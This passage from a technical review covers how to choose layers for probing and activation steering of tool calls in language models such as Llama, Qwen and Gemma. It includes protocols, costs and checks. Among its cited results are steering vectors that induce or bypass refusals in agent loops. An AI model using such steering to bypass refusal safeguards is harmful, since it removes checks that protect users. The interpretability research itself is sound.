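In the two middle layers, vectors from the other version of the model were 78% to 93% as accurate as the model's own. At the last layer, the tuned model's vectors were only 54% as accurate on the base model as the base model's own. The base model's vectors were about 95% as accurate on the tuned model as the tuned model's own, so the two versions are still partly similar at that layer.

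Tuning may add a component to the last layer that mainly raises the score of the next token. The tuned model's vectors would then point partly along directions that mean little in the base model. Wu and colleagues' measurements of the steering vectors fit this idea. At the last layer, the average cosine similarity between these vectors and the output directions of the tool names is 1.5 to 1.9 times as high in tuned models as in base models. It rises from 0.07 to 0.12 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.12 to 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B.

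The size of the drop at the last layer varies between models. With tuned vectors, accuracy on the base version of Gemma 3 12B fell from 33% at the second tested depth to 22% at the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 67% to 62%.

The two versions of Gemma may share a representation of the request's topic rather than a way of choosing tools, since a text encoder identifies the tool about as well. On Gemma 3 4B, the vectors transferred much less well when each version used its own prompt template. If a comparison changes both the template and the tuning, an effect of the template can look like an effect of tuning.

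In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time by setting its weights to zero, which let the hidden state pass through almost unchanged. They tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one distilled from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

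Within each family, the layers that mattered most for maths were the same across versions: layer 23 in Qwen (0.82 of the depth) and layers 15 and 18 in Llama (0.47 and 0.56). Removing a critical layer typically cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. Both distilled versions were distilled from the same teacher, but each still had its own family's critical layers.

This is good evidence that later training didn't create the difference between the families on maths tasks. That conclusion may not apply to tool calling, which many models learn largely after pre-training. The pattern also depends on the task, since no single layer was critical when Nepal and colleagues repeated the test on factual questions.

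Instruction tuning also seems to preserve some of the ways models compensate for an edit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measured how much backup neurons restore a model's answer after an ablation weakens it. In three comparisons, the backups restored 11% to 27% of the lost signal in base models and 6% to 11% in tuned ones. If later layers compensate more strongly in one model family than in another, steering at early layers would work less well in the family that compensates more. Instruction tuning need not be the cause of such a difference if the base models already have it. However, the study didn't involve tool calls.

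### Pre-training

Base models also differ in how late they turn information about a tool into scores for its name. Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the output projection directly to the hidden states of earlier layers, and checked which tool's first token scored highest. Guessing would be right about 29% of the time.

| Base model | Layer | Relative depth | Closest tool vector | Logit lens |
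|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 0.79 | 44% | 45% |
| | 33 (last) | 0.97 | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28 | 0.78 | 61% | 28% |
| | 35 (last) | 0.97 | 62% | 62% |

At about the same relative depth, the logit lens could identify the tool in Gemma but performed at chance in Qwen. Tool vectors still worked well at that layer in Qwen, so the information was present in another form. The same contrast appears in the tuned models, where the output direction overtakes the steering vector later in Qwen than in Gemma, so instruction tuning is probably not the original cause. However, the logit lens can mislead at earlier layers because it applies the model's final normalisation, which is fitted to the last layer.

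Qwen's pre-training may also have included more text that resembles tool calls than Gemma's did. When Wu and colleagues wrote the opening of a JSON call into the prompt, the Qwen 3 4B base model named the correct tool for 80% of requests, while the Gemma 3 4B base model did so for about 1%. How such text would affect the best layer is unclear. Wu and colleagues write that it "remains open" which training stage builds the tool-use mechanism.

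Comparing models of the same shape should help isolate the effect of training. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and the same number of attention heads. In the tool-calling studies, their best layers are usually only one or two layers apart. If that gap is real, training is the most likely cause, although the models also split text into tokens differently, with Llama's vocabulary about four times as large.

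In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) included both models in a comparison across seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, and used one rule to select layers. The rule picks the layer where steering in both directions has the largest combined effect.

| Model | Number of layers | Size of hidden state | Chosen layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 11–13 | 0.34–0.41 |
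| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 12–16 | 0.38–0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 13–15 | 0.41–0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 17–19 | 0.61–0.68 |

Three models with the same shape but different training have similar best layers, while Qwen, which has a different shape, has much later ones. Architecture could explain this pattern better than training, but Qwen was also trained on different data, and results from one model aren't enough to separate the two effects. There is also no obvious reason why four fewer layers and a slightly smaller hidden state would push the best layer deeper.

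### Architecture

Wu and colleagues compared how attention and feed-forward blocks contribute to tool choice. They replaced one component's output at a time with the output it produced on a request for a different tool, then measured how much the original tool's score changed. In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest attention head had about three times the effect of the strongest feed-forward block (6.48 versus 2.13). In Qwen 3 4B, the two effects were nearly equal (0.44 versus 0.41).

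A single attention head may contribute less in Qwen than in Gemma because Qwen has 32 heads per layer and Gemma has 8. The contrast disappears when we compare whole blocks. Replacing all of a layer's attention output at the last prompt token closed 44% of the gap between the tools at Gemma's layer 23 and 41% at Qwen's layer 24. Replacing the feed-forward output at the same layers closed only 2% and 3%. Attention seems to bring in the information about the tool in both families, at almost the same relative depth (0.68 and 0.67).

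Gemma's attention pattern may also help explain why its best layer differs. In Gemma 3, only every sixth layer can attend to the whole prompt, and the others attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Counting from 0, the full-attention layers are 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. Gemma's two strongest heads are both in layer 17, and the large effect of whole-block patching is at layer 23. This may be a coincidence, and the prompts were probably short enough for the other layers to attend to all of them. With a long tool list, however, information from early in the prompt could reach the last token directly only at the full-attention layers, so the best layer might move in steps of six. Repeating the experiment with prompts well over 1,024 tokens would test this.

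Qwen 3.5 also mixes two kinds of attention. In its smallest model, 18 of the 24 layers use linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size, and six use ordinary attention. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed each group separately. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, fell from 49% to 25% without the linear layers and to 21% without the ordinary ones. The six ordinary layers therefore seem to matter about as much as the 18 linear ones. But removing either group damages the model too much to show where it makes a particular decision. In Qi and colleagues' study, the best layers for two larger Qwen 3.5 models were close to Llama's, so there is no sign that mixing the two kinds of attention shifts the best layer much.

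There is little evidence on mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward block with several "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. The closest comparison is between Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B, which have the same developer, number of layers and hidden-state size. Qi and colleagues found that the best layer differed by one between the two models for each of the two labels they used. The models' training also differs, but the result gives little reason to expect that using experts has a large effect on the best layer.

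The growth of the hidden state could also shift the best layer for steering. Each block normalises the hidden state before using it, so a push of fixed length has less effect on a longer state. Raj measures the relative strength of a push as

η = |α| × m / r

where m is the average length of the steering vectors at a layer and r is the typical length of the hidden state there. If m is 20 and α is 1, then η is 0.4 when r is 50 but only 0.2 when r is 100. Two models could carry out the same steps at the same depths and still have different best layers at equal α, because their hidden states grow at different rates. Gemma 3 may be especially likely to differ, because it also normalises each block's output before adding it to the hidden state, which Llama and Qwen don't do.

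This explanation is still a conjecture. Raj notes that the size of the hidden state varies with depth and architecture, but chose layers at equal α rather than equal η. Repeating the selection at equal η would show how much deeper Qwen's best layer still is.

Broader studies of which layers matter don't support a simple rule for each model family. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found that removing middle layers does the most damage in both Qwen and Llama, with more variation from layer to layer in Llama.

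*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) found a more scattered pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the most important layers, measured by removal, were 0, 1, 2, 7, 14 and 31. A measure based on LoRA fine-tuning instead ranked layers 24 to 31 highest. Only layer 31 is on both lists, so the choice of measure can matter more than the choice of family. In three Mamba models, which use no attention, the most important layers were mainly near the beginning and the end. This suggests that a large difference in architecture can change which layers matter most, though the Mamba models were also much smaller and trained differently.

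### Output format

Qwen 3 starts a tool call with a special token, so it may have to select between a call and ordinary text before its first output token. Llama 3.1 starts a call with a curly bracket, which may allow that selection to happen a few tokens later. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't predict which model's best layer should be deeper.

The clearest gap between the families appeared even when the tool-call format was the same. In Wu and colleagues' steering tests, every prompt ended with the same JSON opening, just before the tool's name, but steering began to work at a later layer in Qwen than in Llama. Format could still have an indirect effect, because a JSON opening is closer to what Llama saw in training than to Qwen's usual format.

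A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same tool calls, one with a special opening token and the other with plain JSON. If the best layer for predicting a call differed more between these copies than between two copies trained on the same format, the format would be the cause.

### How to separate architecture from training

The most direct experiment would train two architectures on each of two datasets. The relative depths below are invented.

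| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Architecture B | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Changing the architecture moves the best layer by 0.10, averaged over the datasets, while changing the dataset moves it by only 0.02, averaged over the architectures. Each combination of architecture and dataset needs several runs with different random starting weights, because the best layer may vary with these weights alone. The models could be small, as long as they can learn to call tools.

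A researcher could test whether training changes the best layer by measuring it in checkpoints (saved copies) of one model from throughout pre-training and instruction tuning. Because the architecture stays the same, any change in the best layer is caused by training. If the best layer doesn't change after an early checkpoint, architecture becomes a more likely explanation, although the data seen before that checkpoint could also have fixed it.

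The label has to mean the same thing at every checkpoint. "The model made a call" is a poor label because an early checkpoint may never make one. Pairs of requests for different tools, with the opening of the call already in the prompt, would work better. The researcher could then record the depth at which copying the hidden-state difference closes half the gap between the two tools' scores. The researcher should use the same plain template for every checkpoint and leave out pairs with almost no gap.

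Nepal and colleagues' study comes closest to this design, comparing four training variants of each architecture on one fixed measure. It covers maths rather than tools, and it varies only the training after pre-training. A similar study of tool choice could start with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, which are public. If the base Llama passes one half by layer 16 and the base Qwen only after layer 21, instruction tuning can't explain the difference.

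## Repeating the choice for a new model

A probe and steering vector built for Llama 3.1 8B would be useless in Qwen3-8B, because each model learns its own meaning for the numbers in its hidden states. They would still load without an error, since both models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The reusable parts are mostly text and code.

| Item | What to do for the new model |
|---|---|
| Requests and tool descriptions | Reuse, in the new model's chat template |
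| Code and the rule for choosing a layer | Reuse, after checking how the code numbers the layers |
| Range of relative depth | Reuse as a starting point |
| Labels from annotators | Reuse |
| Labels from the model's own answers or calls | Collect again |
| Probe and steering vector | Fit again |
| Layer, steering strength and probe threshold | Choose again |

Wang and colleagues call choosing the layer again for a new model "essential for transfer", but they don't report testing a layer copied from the old model. A developer can run that test by making sure the new model's sweep includes the layer at the same relative depth as the one chosen for the old model.

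### A protocol for the move

1. Run the new model without steering, in its own template. If it never makes a valid call, fix the prompt or the tool format first.
2. Collect the labels that depend on the model.
3. Save the hidden states, fit a probe at every layer and choose the layer to read.
4. Make a separate shortlist of layers to steer. Relative depths from 0.50 to 0.75 are a reasonable start, since 19 of the 21 published choices for tool calling fall there.
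5. Compute a new vector at each shortlisted layer and test several strengths, using prompts like those in the finished application.
6. Fix the layer and strength, choose the threshold on validation prompts, and test the result once on new ones.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also chooses the two layers separately. It finds the layer to read by scoring a difference-of-means classifier at all 32 layers and taking the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

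*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) shows the risk of using one layer for both probing and steering. In a multimodal model, a probe for emotion was most accurate at layer 27, but steering there worked no better than using a random direction. Steering worked best at layer 19. The probe reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20, so the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy would have been a much better guess for where to steer in this case.

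The starting range is less reliable for very deep models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) looked for the best layer to detect hallucinations in three Qwen3 models. At one of its two token positions, the median best layer was 19 of 28, 25 of 36 and 53 of 64. Their distances from the end (9, 11 and 11 layers) vary less than their relative depths (0.68, 0.69 and 0.83). For tool conflicts, however, Qi and colleagues found that relative depth predicted the larger models' layers well. Layer 25 of 36 corresponds to layer 44 of 64 by relative depth but to layer 53 by distance from the end, so a shortlist for a 64-layer model should cover both.

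### What the sweeps cost

Saving one hidden state per layer for 1,000 prompts takes little space:

1,000 prompts × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 262 MB

This takes one pass per prompt, but labeling can take far more work. Cheng and colleagues measured tool necessity with ten answers per prompt, which means generating 10,000 answers for 1,000 prompts. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* labels each task from a single answer, which takes a tenth of the work but gives noisier labels.

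A steering sweep can't reuse saved answers, because each combination of layer and strength produces new ones. The table assumes 200 prompts and hardware that generates 1,000 tokens per second in total.

| | Full sweep | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × strengths | 32 × 8 | 5 × 4 |
| Answers | 51,200 | 4,000 |
| Time at 128 tokens per answer | 1.8 hours | 9 minutes |
| Time at 2,000 tokens per answer | 28 hours | 2.2 hours |

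The full sweep may be worth running for a small model with short answers. The shortlist matters more for reasoning models and for agents that take many turns per task. Control vectors also increase the compute needed, since each one needs its own set of answers.

If the new model has a dedicated token for opening tool calls, researchers can first apply the log-probability measure that Chen and colleagues used in August to every layer. They can then shortlist layers based on those results rather than on depths that worked in other models.

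Researchers steering other behaviours have also used short lists of layers. For *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool built on Qwen3.5-4B, researchers tested six layers with four prompts and three style directions, for a total of 72 combinations. Layers 18 to 24 gave the best balance between a visible change and fluent text, and they chose layer 21. Earlier and later layers tended to give weaker steering or unstable output. Four prompts may be enough to find this range, but they are too few to rank the layers within it.

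A short list of layers can also miss the useful band. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested steering at three layers per model, with up to five strengths at each. It worked in four model families but had no effect on Gemma 4 at any of the three layers. The useful layer may lie between them, or the vector or the strengths may be wrong for Gemma. Testing more layers would help distinguish these explanations.

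Testing more layers may still not identify a single best one. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) compares seven layers, and layer 48 was slightly ahead on log-probabilities and layer 44 on the model's actual choices. For tool calling, the choice of layer should be based on the model's actual calls.

### Changes that call for a fresh check

A model can need a new check even if its name stays the same. There is evidence that most of the changes below affect probes or steering, but very little on whether they change which layer is best.

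Probes on late layers may be the most likely to fail after fine-tuning, since the tuned Gemma 3 4B's tool vectors carried over to the base version much better in the middle layers than at the last one. However, Wu and colleagues didn't use steering in this comparison.

**A new template or system prompt.** In *Where to Steer*, steering Qwen 1.5 14B at a fixed layer moved 83% of prompts in the intended direction. With a system message that discouraged the behaviour, the share fell to 69%. For a few behaviours, the average effect reversed under changed prompts. Using a predictor to choose a layer for each prompt raised the share only from 69% to 72%, so the choice of layer may explain only a small part of the drop, although the predictor was not trained on the changed prompts.

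**A new call format.** The July test with JSON by Chen and colleagues suggests that computing a new vector isn't always enough.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* asked models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% in Llama 3.3 70B, because the models described calls without making valid ones. A probe trained to predict whether a model makes a call would therefore have almost no positive examples. Built-in reasoning also matters, since Esakkiraja and colleagues could reverse far more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when that reasoning was switched on.

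Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) shows that probes can still work on a quantised model, with a peak near layer 14 for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset. Finding out whether quantisation moved the peak requires a comparison with the original model. Running the same prompts through both versions provides one, and adds only one pass per prompt.

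A fresh check can start with about 200 prompts, testing the current layer and a few layers on either side. A wider sweep is needed only if the results have dropped or a neighbouring layer is clearly better.

### From chat to agent loops

The most detailed evidence covers the move from single requests to agent loops. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (July 2026), Pinto compared ordinary chat with an agent loop that had dummy tools. The steering induced or bypassed refusals rather than changing tool calls, and the layer stayed fixed. Pinto tested a range of steering strengths in both settings and fitted curves to find the strength that produces half the full effect.

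| Model | Steering | Half-effect strength in chat | In the agent loop | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

The curves levelled off at almost the same height in chat and in the agent loop, so the vectors still worked in the loop. But the strength needed for half the full effect fell in three models, rose in Llama and hardly changed in the smallest Qwen. For Qwen2.5 7B's refusals, it was 17 in chat and just over a third of that in the agent loop. The rise in Llama is less certain, because its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule for selecting strengths. Pinto left out two model-and-steering combinations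 whose fitted values were unreliable.

Testing only one steering strength in both settings would be misleading. In Llama, the effect in the agent loop ranged from 7% to 111% of the effect in chat, depending on the strength, so the agent loop could appear either to almost cancel steering or to slightly amplify it.

No shortcut reliably predicts the shift. Hidden states were about 9% to 14% shorter in the agent prompts, so a push of fixed size was relatively stronger there. This would lower the half-effect strength in every model, yet Llama's rose. Pinto also predicted the shift for Gemma before testing it, and got the direction wrong.

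The table also shows why a strength shouldn't be copied between models. The largest half-effect strength in chat is 479 times the smallest. Dividing each strength by the typical length of its model's hidden states reduces that ratio to about 22, which helps in choosing a range to test but not a final value.

For tool calling, the practical advice is to repeat the strength sweep inside the real agent loop. It is unknown whether the layer should change too. Real loops may differ from chat more than Pinto's loop did. The agent prompt in one of Pinto's comparisons had 188 tokens, while Gong and colleagues' telecom conversations had thousands.

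### Alternatives to choosing one layer

Joining the hidden states from all layers avoids the need to choose one, and it gave the best AUROC on all six models in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. A probe for a new model still needs new labels, weights, penalty and threshold.

Two neighbouring layers may be enough for a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a broad plateau with a peak at layer 23 in both a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model. Its probes read layers 23 and 24, and adding a third layer improved the AUROC by less than the width of its confidence interval.

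A probe can also learn how much weight to give each layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built such probes to detect toxic prompts and classify sentiment. Their simpler version first combines the tokens within each layer ℓ into one vector v(ℓ), then combines the layers:

s(ℓ) = tanh(w·v(ℓ)), a(ℓ) = e^s(ℓ) / Σ e^s, v = Σ a(ℓ)v(ℓ)

Here w is a learned vector, a(ℓ) is the weight of layer ℓ, and a linear classifier takes the result v as input. For Llama 3.2 3B, the weighting adds about 100,000 parameters.

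On a collection of toxic prompts, this probe reached an F1 of 80.5%, compared with 73.5% for simple pooling over tokens and layers. A larger attention-based version with 35 million parameters reached 84.5%. The simpler probe raised the average processing time per prompt from 26 to 31 milliseconds, while running a separate safety model first raised it to between 88 and 123 milliseconds. The three methods ranked the same on Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, but each model needed its own trained probe.

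The learned weights are a poor guide to which layer to steer. The tanh function keeps every s(ℓ) between −1 and 1, so one layer's weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times another's. With 29 sets of hidden states (28 layers and the input), a single layer can get at most 21% of the total weight, even if it contains all the useful information.

This kind of probe also needs more data. It reads every token, so saving the hidden states for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens would take about 131 GB in the 32-layer example, rather than 262 MB. The smallest dataset in the paper had 7,000 examples, and it is unclear how well the method works with fewer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* got good results from 900 tasks, so the joined linear probe is easier to try first for tool calls.

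Steering can also use different layers for different requests. *Where to Steer* trains a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. The network is trained on results from every layer, so a full sweep is still necessary, but training then takes less than a minute. On Llama 2 7B, the average effect of steering per unit of strength rose from 1.26 to 1.50.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, extended this to several layers at once, using yes-or-no questions about personality traits. They steered 200 training prompts at each of 32 layers separately, which took 6,400 passes instead of the 992,000 needed to test every set of three layers. They then trained a network to rank the layers for a new prompt. Steering at the three top-ranked layers gave 93% of the best possible improvement on Llama 3 8B and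 66% on Aya Expanse 8B.

A simpler method used two fixed sets of three layers, one for each answer, and a classifier to predict which answer to steer towards. It matched or beat the ranking network in 8 of 12 comparisons on Llama and all 12 on Aya. However, finding those sets took the full 992,000 passes. When only 6,400 passes were used to find them, the fixed sets still won every comparison on Aya but lost 8 of 12 on Llama.

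For tool calling, a similar method would use a necessity probe to choose between one set of layers for inducing calls and another for suppressing them. This is untested for tool calls, but it would be worth trying before a network that ranks layers. Using more layers also increases the total push. For one trait on Llama, severe losses of fluency rose from 30 cases with three layers to 624 with five. A new model needs new vectors, layer measurements and classifiers, and Nelwan and Wicaksono say a new prompt template also requires retraining.

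### Accepting or rejecting a layer

Before using the chosen layer, a developer should be able to confirm that:

- the probe beats a text encoder on new requests, or the developer has decided to use the encoder instead
- the steering layer isn't at the edge of the shortlist, where a better one might lie just outside
- steering beats vectors of the same length computed from shuffled labels
- the call rate moves steadily in one direction over the range of strengths in use
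- valid calls and correct answers improve, compared with simply adding a constant to the call token's score where the model has one
- the results hold with the real template, tool list and agent loop, and with renamed tools

The developer should also record the model version, template, precision and layer numbering, because a later change to any of them can otherwise go unnoticed.

Some failures suggest a bad layer, while others have a different cause.

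| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is accurate, but steering is no better than a random vector | The layer is too late, or later layers don't use this direction | Earlier layers, then a different vector |
| Steering has no effect at any shortlisted layer | The list has a gap, or the push is too weak | More layers, and strengths scaled to the hidden state's length |
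| A stronger push reverses the effect | The layer responds unevenly to strength | Neighbouring layers |
| Calls increase, but many are malformed | The push is too strong | A lower strength, then another layer |
| The best layer changes with the random seed | Several layers are nearly tied | The tied layer that needs the weakest push |
| Calls increase just as much on requests that need no tool | Nothing selects which requests to steer | A probe as a gate |
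| The model makes no calls at any layer or strength | The model may not know the call format | Worked examples in the prompt, or another model |
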